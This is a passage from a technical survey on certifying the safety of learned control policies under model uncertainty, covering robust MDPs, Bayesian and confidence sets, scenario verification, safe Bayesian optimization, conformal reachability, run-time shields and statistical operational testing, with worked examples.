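Without rectangularity, finding the best robust policy is NP-hard in general. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2026) look for a compromise in *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs*. They start from a parametric MDP, whose transition probabilities are known formulas with unknown parameters. In their example, a Mars rover communicates through two satellite channels with unknown reliabilities θ₁ and θ₂. The probability of success at each position is v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂, with known weights v₁ and v₂.

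Their method learns an interval for each formula from the data, then keeps only the parameter values that satisfy all the intervals. Suppose the rover's data put θ₁ between 0.7 and 0.9 at one position, and the average of θ₁ and θ₂ between 0.6 and 0.7 at another. Then θ₂ must lie between 0.3 and 0.7. This limits the probability of success at a position that uses only the second channel, even if the rover has never been there, whereas ordinary interval learning would allow any value from 0 to 1.

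The remaining parameter values still link different states, so the planner relaxes the problem. In the tightest of its three relaxations, it may use a different parameter vector for each state and action, but each vector must satisfy every interval. The drone example shows that even this relaxation can be too pessimistic. The guaranteed value is still a valid lower bound, though, because enlarging the set of models can only lower it. *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (2025) points out that, by contrast, earlier methods for MDPs whose states consist of several variables could not guarantee a valid lower bound.

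Occasionally no parameter vector satisfies all the intervals, a conflict that would go unnoticed if the intervals were treated separately. If the formulas are right, such a conflict has probability at most δ, the permitted error, so it is evidence that the formulas are wrong.

### Credible sets and confidence sets

A designer can build the set from a posterior or from a confidence bound that needs no prior. Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, compared the two. Their standard confidence set contains every distribution within a distance of

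√( (2/n) ln( S·A·2^S / δ ) )

of the observed frequencies, where n is the number of observations of that state and action, S the number of states and A the number of actions. The distance is the sum of the absolute differences between probabilities, so it is never more than 2. With three states, one action, ten observations and 90% confidence, the radius is 1.05, which excludes little. The 2^S term makes the radius grow roughly with the square root of S.

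The credible set uses the same distance but takes the smallest radius at which the set contains the required share of the posterior. This helps most when the prior is informative. In an inventory problem with demand known to follow a bell curve, credible sets gave much tighter estimates than confidence sets. They were only slightly better with an uninformative prior on RiverSwim, a standard test in which an agent swims against a current.

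Both kinds of set were too conservative. In a test with one transition and a permitted error rate of 5%, neither method's estimate exceeded the true return in any of 200 simulated datasets. Petrik and Russell explain that a set containing the true model gives a valid bound for every policy and every assignment of values to states, but the designer needs a bound for only one of each. Their algorithm, RSVF, alternates between solving the robust MDP and building a smaller set that is safe for the values found so far. Its error rate reached the intended 5% in that test but was still 0% on full MDPs.

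These tests favour the Bayesian methods because the researchers drew the true models from the prior. The guarantees also differ, because one based on a credible set holds with a stated posterior probability rather than at a confidence level.

### Aiming at a percentile directly

The percentile criterion turns the posterior-share claim into an objective: find the policy π with the highest y such that

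Pr( ρ(π, P) ≥ y ) ≥ 1 − δ

where ρ is the expected return and P follows the posterior. Lobo, Zick and colleagues (2024), in *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe this problem as NP-hard and propose an approximation that needs no explicit set. At each state, their algorithm draws distributions from the posterior, computes the expected value of the next step under each, and takes a low percentile of the results. It splits the permitted error over the states.

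They illustrate the difference with a single move that earns 0.25 in two outcomes and loses 1 in the third, which has a posterior mean probability of 1/21. At 80% confidence, the worst-case return over a credible set is 0.025. They report 0.17 for the percentile, but an exact calculation gives 0.153, still about six times the credible-set figure. For the pump, the same approach lowers the four-week bound from 10.6% to 8.8% because it allocates none of the permitted error to the harmless lower ends of the intervals. It does not reach 4.9% because it still treats the two states separately.

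The advantage grows with the number of states. At the 95% level, with 50 states and plenty of data, a credible set is about five times as wide in at least one direction as the set the algorithm implicitly uses. The table shows the return that each method's policy reached in 95% of test models drawn from the posterior.

| Method | RiverSwim | Inventory | Pest control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile at each state | 68.5 | 458 | −4,577 |
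| Credible sets, optimised shape | 67.9 | 454 | −5,408 |
| Credible sets, standard shape | 67.3 | 370 | −6,013 |
| Confidence sets | 51.5 | 0 | −9,127 |

Optimising the shape of the credible set recovered most of the loss in the inventory problem but not in pest control. When the researchers required only 70% confidence, a competing method that maximises average return and offers no confidence guarantee did better than theirs on RiverSwim and pest control.

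### Checking sampled models

A designer who already has a policy can avoid building a set at all. The designer draws N models independently from the posterior and uses a model checker to test whether the policy meets the requirement in each. If the policy fails in more than 1% of the posterior, it passes all N tests with a probability below 0.99^N. This falls below 0.1% at

N = ln(0.001) / ln(0.99) ≈ 687.3

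so 688 passes give 99.9% confidence that the policy fails in at most 1% of the posterior. The number does not depend on how many states or unknown parameters the system has, although each test takes longer for a larger model. Shared parameters cause no difficulty either, because every draw is a complete, consistent model.

The 99.9% confidence refers to luck in drawing the models, not to uncertainty about the system. Raising it to 99.9999% takes only 1,375 passes, whereas reducing the 1% limit to 0.1% would take 6,905.

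The calculation assumes that the designer fixed the policy before drawing the models. Suppose a search tries 1,000 policies on the same 688 models, and each policy fails in 1% of the posterior. If their failures are unrelated, there is a 63% chance that at least one passes every test. The designer can correct for a search over 1,000 candidates by raising N to 1,375. It is simpler to draw 688 new models for the chosen policy, which takes only computing time. But if that policy fails and the designer returns to the search, the next candidate needs new models too.

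*Learning Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes (2023)* instead computes one policy that is robust to all the sampled parameters and is intended to be robust to unseen ones too. A guarantee for such a policy must account for how it was fitted to the samples.

### Experiments with parametric MDPs

In *Scenario-Based Verification of Uncertain Parametric MDPs*, Badings, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2021) sample parameters that vary in the world, such as the weather on different days, without needing to know their distribution. In their main example, they bound the share of days on which a drone can carry a load across a valley with the required probability. Several thousand samples were enough for tight bounds across many benchmarks, including a version of the drone problem with 900 random parameters.

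They assume that the operator observes the weather before take-off, so the model checker may compute a different policy for each sample, and their result does not certify a single policy. In the earlier example with two buttons, this method would give a satisfaction probability of 100%, although no single policy can guarantee more than 50% in both models.

The method also works when some samples fail. If 20 of 100 samples violate a fixed requirement, Badings and colleagues' theorem guarantees with 90% confidence that at least 65.4% of all cases satisfy it. An ordinary binomial bound gives about 74%, and it is valid here because each sample passes or fails independently. Their paper also corrects a technical error in its predecessor, *Scenario-Based Verification of Uncertain MDPs* (Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues, 2019), so engineers should use the later formulas.

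Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024), in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, certify a single policy across environments without assuming that the transition probabilities of the sampled environments are known. In most of their tests, they collected trajectories from 600 environments, using half to train the policy and half to verify it. For each verification environment, they learned an interval MDP and computed the policy's worst-case performance on it. The lowest of these values is the performance guarantee, and a theorem bounds the risk that the policy performs worse than this in a new environment.

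| Task | Lowest true success probability | Certified probability | Risk bound | Share of 1,000 new environments below the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | 0.711 | 0.710 | 2.7% | 0.3% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 0.595 | 0.590 | 2.7% | 0.4% |
| Semi-autonomous vehicle | 0.785 | 0.777 | 2.7% | 0.4% |

The certified probabilities are close to the true ones because the researchers had up to a million trajectories from each environment. The risk bound depends mainly on the number of environments. With 300 exactly known environments, it would be 1.5% at the same 99% confidence. The rest of the actual bound allows for errors in the learned intervals. Ignoring the five worst environments can raise the guarantee, but it also raises the risk bound to 5.2%.

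### Are worst-case policies too cautious to use?

A policy that must be safe under every plausible model can be too cautious to be useful. In Lobo and colleagues' inventory problem, the policy from confidence sets earned zero, presumably because it never bought any stock. A drone with a robust policy may take a long detour on every flight because the short route is dangerous in strong wind. If the set of plausible models includes a rare storm in which no route is safe, no policy can be certified, even though the drone could fly safely on most days.

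More data reduce this caution. If the pump's logs were ten times as long with the same proportions, the worst-case probability of failing within four weeks would fall from 10.6% to 2.3%, compared with 1.0% under the posterior means. An operator with ten identical pumps could collect that much data in the same time by pooling their logs. This works only if the pumps share the same probabilities, because pooling different pumps would make the intervals too narrow.

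Knowing the formulas for the transition probabilities can help even more. The largest rover model in Schnitzer and colleagues' 2026 tests has 9.6 million transitions but only six unknown parameters and 1,543 distinct formulas. Dividing the permitted error among the formulas instead of the transitions would narrow Gaussian intervals by about 23%. Transitions with the same formula can also share observations. Schnitzer and colleagues report substantially tighter results than with intervals alone, even though their baseline already pooled identical formulas.

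Neither remedy helps with a real storm, because more data would only confirm that it is dangerous. The designer must either exclude such storms from the operating conditions or accept a stated risk, as in the guarantees that hold for all but 2.7% of environments.

Robust planning can also be too cautious because it does not account for what the policy could learn in use. In a rectangular model, an observation in one state gives no information about another, so the optimal policy does not need to remember it. A real drone could measure the wind on the first part of its flight and take the short route if the air is calm. Schnitzer and colleagues note that the best robust policy for several environments may need memory. Their risk theorem covers policies with memory, but evaluating such policies on interval MDPs takes more computation and gives overly conservative bounds.

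## What becomes of the guarantee when the posterior is wrong?

A robust policy is safe in every model in a set, which the designer often derives from a posterior. If the posterior is wrong, the true system may lie outside the set. The proof is still valid, but it shows only that the policy succeeds with at least the stated probability if the system behaves as the model describes. A posterior can make that condition false in four ways.

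### Four sources of error

An optimistic prior can raise a certificate without any new evidence. Suppose the cart's engineers replace the uniform prior on q with one that adds 18 imaginary clean climbs. After one real slide in eight test moves, the mean of q is 0.07 instead of 0.2, and the resampled average for the new lane rises from 0.742 to 0.919. The calculation is correct in both cases, and data eventually remove the prior's error. If the true q is 0.3, both priors give a mean within 0.01 of it after a thousand moves.

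More data don't help if the true system is not among the models considered. Suppose q is 0.1 on dry days and 0.5 on wet days, half of all days are wet, and the engineers assume a single constant q. After a thousand moves spread over many days, the posterior settles near 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.014. It gives a 95% probability that the policy succeeds at least 56% of the time. This bound holds for the average over all days, which is 60%, but on a wet day the policy succeeds only 31% of the time. After ten thousand moves, the engineers would be more certain that q is near 0.3 but would still know no more about wet days.

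Approximate inference can distort the posterior even if the prior and the model class are right. The proof then guarantees safety only under the approximate posterior. Suppose a policy is safe as long as an unknown offset lies within one standard deviation of the exact posterior's mean. The correct probability of safety is 68%, but an approximation with the same mean and a fifth of the variance gives 97%.

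Finally, the system can change after training. A proof that uses last year's data still describes last year's cart, which had new tyres.

### How the inference method affects the certificate

Wicker and colleagues used their one-obstacle layout to compare Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which samples the posterior, with variational inference, which fits a Gaussian to it. The variational posterior had 5 to 10 times less epistemic uncertainty, measured as the variance of the BNN's predictions, so the standard deviations were two to three times smaller.

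| Policy | Inference method | Successful runs | Average bound | Certified cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | variational | 83.2% | 0.399 | 69.6% |
| Learned | HMC | 78.9% | 0.212 | 63.9% |
| Synthesised | variational | 100% | 0.762 | 85.1% |
| Synthesised | HMC | 94% | 0.789 | 80.8% |

For the learned policies, the inference method known to understate uncertainty produced a bound almost twice as high. Wicker and colleagues attribute this to the narrower posterior. If the sampled networks agree more closely, they send the object to fewer cells, and more of the posterior passes the verifier's check. An engineer who chose the inference method with the best certificate could therefore end up with the most overconfident model.

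The comparison does not show that either certificate was false. Every success rate is above the corresponding bound, but the two are not directly comparable, because the success rates are measured over 500 runs and the bounds are averaged over all cells. A certificate is false if the policy's probability of success from any cell is below that cell's bound, and the paper does not compare them cell by cell. It is also unclear whether the runs used the real dynamics or the BNN. If they used the BNN, they cannot reveal errors in it.

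The comparison also does not isolate the effect of inference. The researchers learned a separate policy with each model, so the higher bound may partly reflect a better policy, although a gap of four percentage points over 500 runs could be due to chance. According to the appendix, the "variational" posterior came from SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to the weights that training passes through and uses no prior over weights. The two models therefore also differed in their priors. After synthesis, HMC had the slightly higher bound, though the synthesised bounds may lack the noise factor. A cleaner test would certify one fixed policy under both posteriors, then run it many times on the real system from the cells with the highest bounds.

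A poor model does not always produce an optimistic certificate. Wicker and colleagues also varied how long they trained the variational model. Its ten-step predictions were far from the truth after 10 passes through the data and close to it after 250, and the guarantees improved along with the predictions.

### Constants that users have to guess

Inference is exact for a GP with a given covariance function and noise level, but safety bounds still depend on constants that the data do not determine. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) examines this problem in SafeOpt, which tunes a system by trying out settings on it. Engineers have used it and its variants to tune robot controllers and deep brain stimulation.

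SafeOpt starts from a few settings that are known to be safe. It fits a GP to the measured performance f and computes a lower bound on f for every other setting. Only settings whose lower bound is above a safety threshold count as safe. Among these, it tests the most uncertain of those that might be the best or might enlarge the safe set, then updates the GP and repeats. The lower bound is μ(x) − β σ(x), which relies on the same kind of error limit as the GP method that builds an interval MDP. One valid choice of β, if the GP's noise variance λ is at most 1, is

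β = B + (R/√λ) √( ln det(I + K/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ) )

Here K contains the covariances among the tested settings, δ is the permitted error probability, and R limits the measurement noise. B, the constant from the interval MDP method, is an upper limit on the RKHS norm of f, so it limits how large and irregular f can be.

To see why B matters, suppose the second term of β is 2, and the GP predicts a performance of 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.2 at an untested setting. Performance below 0 is unsafe. With B = 1, the lower bound is 1.0 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.4, so SafeOpt may test the setting. With B = 5, the lower bound is 1.0 − 7 × 0.2 = −0.4, so SafeOpt does not test it.

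Measurements alone cannot determine B. However many settings the engineers test, some function passes through all the results and still drops far below the GP's mean at an untested setting. Using the norm of the fitted function as B doesn't work either, because it underestimates the true norm, according to work cited in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025).

Fiedler and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, all implementations of SafeOpt and its variants have replaced the valid β with a heuristic value, which voids the safety guarantee. One reason is that the older valid bounds can be so cautious that the algorithm never explores. Their numerical experiments demonstrate the problems that heuristic values cause. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) reports that an invalid limit on the norm led to significant safety violations.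 It concludes that nobody can currently ensure that such algorithms are safe in practice as long as safety depends on this limit.

Fiedler and colleagues propose two main repairs. Real-β-SafeOpt uses a tighter valid formula for β, which restores the guarantee if B is right. LoSBO removes B from the safety argument. It instead requires a limit E on the measurement noise and a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast performance can change between settings. If a tested setting scored 1.0, E is 0.1 and L is 2, every setting within a distance of (1.0 − 0.1)/2 = 0.45 is safe. The GP only chooses which safe setting to test next, so a bad GP wastes tests without making them unsafe. In the experiments, LoSBO outperformed existing methods on several classes of functions.

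*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* objects that the noise limit and the Lipschitz constant are also unknown, and that estimating a Lipschitz constant is about as hard as estimating the norm. It instead overestimates the norm from data and proves that the resulting algorithm is safe. *PACSBO* (2024) also does not require the user to supply the norm in advance. Such a safety proof needs a further assumption about which functions can occur, because the data alone are compatible with any sufficiently large norm. The practical advantage of LoSBO's constants is that an engineer can sometimes derive them from physical limits, such as a sensor's specified accuracy.

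### Checking predictions against new data

A designer can look for errors in a posterior by comparing the model's predictions with data that were not used to fit it. If the model is well calibrated, about 90% of new observations fall inside its 90% intervals. If only 160 out of 200 do, the shortfall is more than four standard deviations, and the model is almost certainly overconfident. This check can reveal errors caused by a narrow approximation or an optimistic prior, even if the designer doesn't know the cause.

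However, the data must be grouped sensibly. On the ramp with wet and dry days, slides occur in 30% of all moves, as the model predicts. The problem shows only when the moves are grouped by day, because the slide rate is close to 10% on some days and 50% on others.

Rare failures are harder to check. Suppose a model predicts one failure in every 10,000 moves, but the true rate is one in 1,000. A test of 1,000 moves has a 37% chance of showing no failures. One-step checks also cannot show whether an unknown stays fixed during a run, as the actuator example showed, so the designer should also compare whole trajectories.

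The new data must also come from the states that the policy will visit. A policy optimised for its certificate may enter regions that the original data barely cover. Wicker and colleagues report that some of their synthesised actions make little intuitive sense in regions that the BNN's training data did not fully cover.

### Correcting a model with held-out data

Conformal prediction uses held-out data to set the width of a model's intervals. If a designer has recorded the model's errors on 99 held-out cases and wants 90% coverage, the interval extends by the 90th smallest error on either side of each new prediction. When the new case comes from the same source as the others, its error is equally likely to take any rank among the 100, so it is among the smallest 90 with probability 90%. This holds even if the prior, posterior or model class is wrong, though a bad model gets wide intervals.

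Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, use this idea to certify policies. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Train a policy and a neural network that predicts the next state.
2. Run the policy from 1,000 random starting states, and record how far the prediction is from the true state at each step.
3. Compute a radius for each step, so that a new trajectory stays within all the radii with probability at least 90%.
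4. Predict the trajectory from 2,000 new starting states, surround each prediction with a tube of these radii, and count the tubes that do not touch the unsafe set.

Errors at successive time steps are related, so step 3 must cover the whole trajectory. The simplest method divides the permitted 10% failure probability among the time steps. With 1,000 calibration runs, this works for at most 100 time steps, because beyond that the probability allowed for each is too small to estimate. The alternative uses each run's largest weighted error, with weights chosen on a separate set of runs. The two methods gave nearly the same result in most experiments.

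If N is the number of new starting states and v the share of safe tubes, the theorem in the paper gives the lower bound

( v − √( ln(2/δ) / (2N) ) ) (1 − α)(1 − δ)

on the probability that the whole run is safe. With N = 2,000, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is 0.829 even if every tube is safe. These settings therefore cannot certify a failure probability below 17%.

The theorem assumes 90% coverage from every starting state, but conformal prediction guarantees it only on average over starting states. Coverage could be 99% from most of them and much lower from a few. The proof therefore needs a small repair. A run is safe if its tube is safe and the true trajectory stays inside that tube, so the probability of safety is at least the true share of safe tubes minus α. Subtracting α instead of multiplying by (1 − α) lowers the best possible bound only slightly, from 0.829 to 0.826. If only half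 the tubes are safe, the reduction is larger, from 0.40 to 0.35.

Ma and colleagues tested the method in seven simulated environments, including one with 72 dimensions, far too many for a grid. They also trained their policies to keep the tubes narrow and safe. On the pole-balancing task, their policy had a useful guarantee for at least 50 steps, or 2.5 seconds, while no competing policy had one beyond 20 steps. Two competing methods did about as well on drone tasks, but only because the drone had learned to stay almost still.

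A designer who wants only a single success probability should first count failures in the calibration runs, because this simpler test can give a much stronger guarantee from the same data. If all 1,000 runs are safe, an exact binomial calculation gives 95% confidence that the probability of failure is below 0.3%. The tubes are still useful during training. They also show where the system might go from each starting state, and the designer can reuse them if the unsafe set changes but the policy's behaviour doesn't.

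Both approaches require many runs on the real system before they can certify the policy. That is easy in a simulator but may be unacceptable for a medical device. Conformal reachability also assumes that the policy observes the full state. Its guarantee holds over repeated draws of the data, so it does not give the probability that a particular certificate is right.

### When the system or the policy changes

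Held-out data do not protect against later changes. For example, if a machine's prediction errors are Gaussian and wear doubles them, intervals that covered 90% of outcomes will cover only 59%.

A Bayesian learner that assumes a constant system may adapt slowly when the system changes. Suppose the cart has slid 100 times in its first 1,000 moves in the new lane, and worn tyres then raise q from 0.1 to 0.3. After 100 more moves, with 30 slides, the posterior mean is still only 0.12, because the old data outweigh the new. A monitor of the last 100 moves would count 30 slides where the model predicted 10, which is more than six standard deviations too many. The designer should therefore test recent data separately and suspend the certificate when they are inconsistent with the model.

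A new policy can invalidate a certificate even if the system is unchanged. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, gives the example of a warehouse agent that trained mostly in the main corridor and then finds a shortcut with a high reward. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but the training data included no forklifts there. Delgrange proposes that the verifier mark such routes as uncertified and update its error estimates as the agent collects data. One possible basis is safe policy improvement, which accepts a new policy only if it is better than the old one in every model that is plausible given the data. Existing versions need a lot of data and work mainly for small, finite systems. The proposal is a research agenda and reports no experiments.

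### Shields

A shield checks each action at run time, so it can protect a system whose policy keeps changing. Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe a standard way to compute the permitted actions. For each state s, value iteration finds risk(s, h), the lowest probability of a safety violation within h steps that any policy can achieve. The risk of an action a is then

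risk(s, a, h) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) risk(s′, h − 1)

The shield permits the action if this risk is at most a limit ε. If no action meets the limit, it permits only the safest one.

Suppose the pit is the cart's only unsafe state and q is 0.2, its posterior mean. At the start, with four moves left, the risk is 0.169 in the old lane and 0.218 in the new one, so a shield with a risk limit of 0.2 permits only the old lane. In the middle cell, with three moves left, the risks are 0.023 and 0.030, so the shield permits both lanes.

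This rule does not keep the total risk below the limit, because it calculates the risk of each action on the assumption that the safest possible actions follow. Suppose a risky action causes an accident 1% of the time and a safe alternative is always available. A shield with a limit of 5% permits the risky action at every step. A policy that takes it ten times has a 9.6% probability of an accident.

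Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, prove that when the permitted risk lies strictly between 0 and 1, no shield can in general make every policy safe without ever interfering with a policy that is already safe. Such a shield is possible if the permitted risk is zero. Their proof uses a system that moves to one of two rooms with equal probability. Each room has a safe action and a fatal one, and the permitted risk is 50%. A policy that takes the fatal action in only one room is therefore safe, while a policy that takes it in both always fails. When the policy chooses the fatal action in the first room, that choice doesn't reveal what it would have done in the second. Blocking the action may interfere with a safe policy, but permitting it in both rooms allows an unsafe one.

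Heck and colleagues therefore study compromises. A pessimistic shield assumes the worst about situations that did not occur, which guarantees safety but blocks the fatal action in both rooms. An optimistic shield assumes the best, so it never interferes with a safe policy but may let an unsafe one through. A third kind permits the fatal action in only one room, chosen in advance. This shield is safe, but permitting anything more would make it unsafe.

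For larger systems, they build a shield of the third kind step by step, starting with only the safest actions. The algorithm then takes choices from a log of the policy's behaviour and adds each one if the worst policy the shield would then permit still meets the limit. The table shows results for a policy that pursues reward without regard to safety. Each entry gives the probability of failure and the share of the policy's choices that the shield permitted.

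| Task and permitted risk | Zero-risk shield | Step-by-step risk limit | Shield built from a log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power management, 1% | 0%, 77% | 47.9%, about 100% | 1.0%, 79% |
| Power management, 20% | 0%, 77% | 47.9%, about 100% | 9.7%, 91% |
| Drone delivery, 20% | 0%, 21% | 24.0%, about 100% | 20.0%, 66% |

In the first row, a shield that limits the added risk of each step left the policy's failure probability at 47.9%, although the permitted risk was 1%. The new shield kept to the limit in all three cases. A version that learns during operation permitted slightly fewer choices. It can permit new choices only after an episode ends, because updating after every step would void the guarantee.

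These guarantees assume full knowledge of the MDP. A shield therefore protects against a bad policy but not a bad model. If the true q is 0.3 but the cart's engineers set it to 0.1, the shield calculates a risk of 0.109 for the new lane and permits it. A cart that always takes that lane actually falls into the pit with probability 0.363.

A shield still leaves less room for modelling error, because its model needs to cover only the parts of the system that affect safety. The designer can also compute the risks for the worst model in a credible set. If the set includes values of q as high as 0.5, the worst-case risk of taking the new lane from the start is 0.51, and the shield blocks that choice until more data arrive. Heck and colleagues note that their shields can provide provable safety with a learned model if the model has formal guarantees on its accuracy.

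### Making a shield readable

Designers usually store a shield as a large table of states and permitted actions, without the reasons those actions are permitted. A single decision tree is often too large to make the shield understandable, partly because a state can have several permitted actions. Rieder and colleagues instead divide the explanation into three levels, so that a person reads only the part that concerns the current situation.

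The first level is a decision tree that sorts states into four categories. Every action meets the risk limit in a safe state, only some do in a critical state, and none do in a dangerous state. In an unsafe state, the violation has already happened. The second level is a separate tree for the states in one leaf of the first, showing which actions the shield permits there. If the user asks why the shield blocked an action, the third level shows what could happen after that action, even if the system takes the safest available actions from then on.

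Rieder and colleagues give the example of a vehicle at position 3 with an obstacle at position 7. The first tree classifies the state as critical because the distance is between 3 and 10 metres. The second tree permits only braking because the distance is below 5 metres; at greater distances, the vehicle could also keep its speed. The third tree shows that keeping its speed would take the vehicle to position 5, where even braking would lead to a collision within two steps. The designer can supply quantities such as the distance so that the trees need not compare raw positions. Rieder and colleagues report that the trees in their experiments are several orders of magnitude smaller than the original shields.

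The trees show why the shield blocks an action, but not why the policy selects one permitted action over another. Any error in the model also carries over to the trees. If the model overestimates how hard the vehicle can brake, the second tree may permit the vehicle to keep its speed when it should already be braking. An expert can notice such errors at the third level, which shows the predicted positions after each action. For example, a test driver who knows the vehicle's braking distance can compare it with the tree's prediction.

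## What evidence does certification in practice ask for?

Proofs and shields are only as reliable as the models they use, so certifiers also want evidence of how a policy behaves in operation. The most direct evidence is a series of test runs.

### Counting test runs

The test by Belzner and Wirsing starts from a uniform prior on a policy's probability p of completing a run safely. After s safe runs and v violations, the posterior is a Beta(s + 1, v + 1) distribution. The confidence that p is at least some required value r is the share of this posterior above r. After n runs without a violation, it equals

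1 − rⁿ⁺¹

The exponent is n + 1 because the uniform prior has the same effect as one extra safe run. The table shows how many runs give 95% confidence.

| Highest acceptable failure probability per run | Runs needed if none fails | Runs needed if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 298 | 472 |
| 0.1% | 2,994 | 4,741 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3.0 billion | 4.7 billion |

Aircraft engineers commonly aim for a catastrophic failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. The 3 billion one-hour runs needed to test for this would take one machine 342,000 years, or a fleet of 10,000 machines 34 years. Checking models sampled from a posterior takes only computing time, but these runs need the real system or a simulator shown to be accurate.

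The calculation also assumes that p stays the same from run to run. A policy that carries its belief over between runs breaks this assumption, because its success probability changes as it learns. The tester can reset the belief before every run, but this only tests the policy as shipped. To test the policy after it has learned in use, the tester has to count a whole period of use as one run, so each run takes far longer.

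### Training a policy to pass the test

Belzner and Wirsing also use this confidence during training. In each round, their algorithm makes 20 slightly altered copies of the policy network, runs each copy once, and moves the network's weights towards the copies that did best. The weight it gives to reward rather than safety is

λ = max(0, c − c_req) / (1 − c_req)

where c is the current confidence and c_req the required one. If the requirement is 98%, the algorithm works only on safety until its confidence exceeds 98%. At 99%, it weights reward and safety equally.

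In the first of two simulated tasks, an agent follows a randomly moving particle as closely as it can without coming within 0.1 of it. The requirement, to be met with 98% confidence, is that at least 85% of 50-step runs have no more than one collision. An easier version allows up to four. Over 60,000 training runs, the share of safe runs settled just above 85%. A separate check of the current policy after every 1,000 runs showed rising confidence, but some policies still failed the check. A variant that used the raw frequency of safe runs instead of the confidence was safer than required and earned less reward.

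In the second task, an agent crosses a five-by-five grid to a corner while an obstacle moves at random. The requirement was 90% safe runs, again with 98% confidence, and the agent exceeded it easily within 20,000 runs. The fastest route also leaves the least time for a collision, so safety and reward did not conflict.

Belzner and Wirsing acknowledge that the confidence during training is only a guide, because it combines runs of many different policies. The printed algorithm also miscounts violations, since in every round it subtracts the running total of safe runs instead of that round's count. If 18 of 20 runs were safe in each of the first two rounds, the count of violations would go from 2 to −14. The final check is unaffected, because it fixes the policy and restarts the count.

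### Stopping as soon as the result is good enough

The final check stops as soon as 98% of the posterior lies on one side of the requirement, so for some policies its error rate exceeds the promised 2%, as in the earlier example with a requirement of 0.8. In the particle task, a policy with a true success probability just under 0.85 should fail, but it passes if its first 24 runs are all safe, and it can still pass later after one or two violations. By run 47, the chance that it has passed is 4.1%. A policy with a true success probability of 0.90 should pass, but it is rejected if two of its first three runs are violations, which happens 2.8% of the time.

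The error rates are highest when a policy's success probability is close to the required 0.85. At exactly 0.85, with no limit on the number of runs, chance fluctuations eventually trigger a verdict, so the probabilities of passing and failing add up to 1. These probabilities barely change for a policy very slightly above or below 0.85. The false positive rate just below the requirement and the false negative rate just above it therefore add up to about 100%, and at least one of them is about 50% or more. Belzner and Wirsing limit the test to 1,000 runs, which leaves some of these cases undecided.

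The promised 2% holds only on average over the uniform prior, under which few policies are close to 0.85. But in the particle task, training for reward under a safety constraint pushed policies towards 0.85, where the test is least reliable.

The simplest remedy is to fix the number of runs in advance and check the result once, at the end. A policy with a success probability below 0.85 passes 25 runs without a violation less than 1.8% of the time. A tester who wants to stop early can use a stricter threshold for the early checks and simulate the whole procedure for many true success probabilities to estimate its error rate.

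### Using the worst prior that fits the evidence

A uniform prior is also a poor description of what engineers know. It gives only a 0.1% probability that the failure probability is below 0.1%, even for a policy that has already been formally verified. But engineers can rarely justify a complete alternative distribution. Strigini, Zhao, Littlewood and others developed conservative Bayesian inference for this situation. Engineers supply a few statements they can defend, and the method uses the prior that gives the least favourable answer among those that fit the statements.

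For example, suppose a proof and experience with similar products make engineers 90% confident that a policy's failure probability is at most 0.01%. They need 95% confidence that it is at most 0.1%. The worst prior puts the 90% at exactly 0.01%, where safe runs support it least, and the remaining 10% just above 0.1%, where safe runs do least to refute it. After n safe runs, the confidence is

0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ / (0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.999ⁿ)

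which reaches 95% after 830 runs. If the engineers instead spread the doubtful 10% evenly over all failure probabilities from 0.01% to 100%, two safe runs appear to be enough. Most of that 10% is then on very high failure probabilities, which even two safe runs make much less likely. Both priors agree with what the engineers said they knew.

The initial statement has to be stronger than the final claim. If the engineers could say only that they were 90% confident the failure probability was at most 0.1%, the worst prior would put all its weight just below and just above 0.1%. No number of safe runs would then raise their confidence above 90%.

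*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) warns that the worst prior depends on the question, and that using the wrong one leads to unjustified optimism. Suppose the engineers have seen 100 safe runs and ask how likely the next run is to fail. The worst place for the doubtful 10% is a failure probability of about 1%, which is high enough to affect the answer but still plausible after 100 safe runs. If they reuse this prior to ask whether the failure probability is at most 0.1%, they get 96% confidence, whereas the correct worst case is 91%.

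Conservative inference can also guide a gradual release. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a scheme that ties each stage of deployment to a lower bound on the probability of operating without failure for a limited future period. Suppose the engineers are 90% confident that a vehicle's software has no dangerous faults. After n safe runs, the lower bound on the probability that the next n runs are also safe is 97.4%, whatever n is. If the next stage is a tenth as long as all previous experience, the bound is 99.6%. The first stage has no previous experience to draw on, so its bound is just 90%, and it should expose few people to risk.

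The same paper cites work by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and co-authors on software that changes between stages. Safe operation before a change can support a claim about the new version if engineers can argue that the change was an improvement. Without such an argument, retraining a policy would reset the count of safe runs to zero. The paper also cites cases where road testing cannot feasibly show the reliability people want from autonomous vehicles, however well the data is analyzed.

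### A theorem for a collision-avoidance table

The Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) developed for large aircraft, shows what formal proof can add for an industrial policy. It advises pilots to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed when another aircraft comes too close. Its core is a table that scores each possible advisory in each situation. The designers modelled encounters as an MDP with a large penalty for a near collision and a small one for disturbing the pilot, and computed the scores by dynamic programming. In flight, the system's measurements of the two aircraft are uncertain, so it weights the scores by its belief about their current state.

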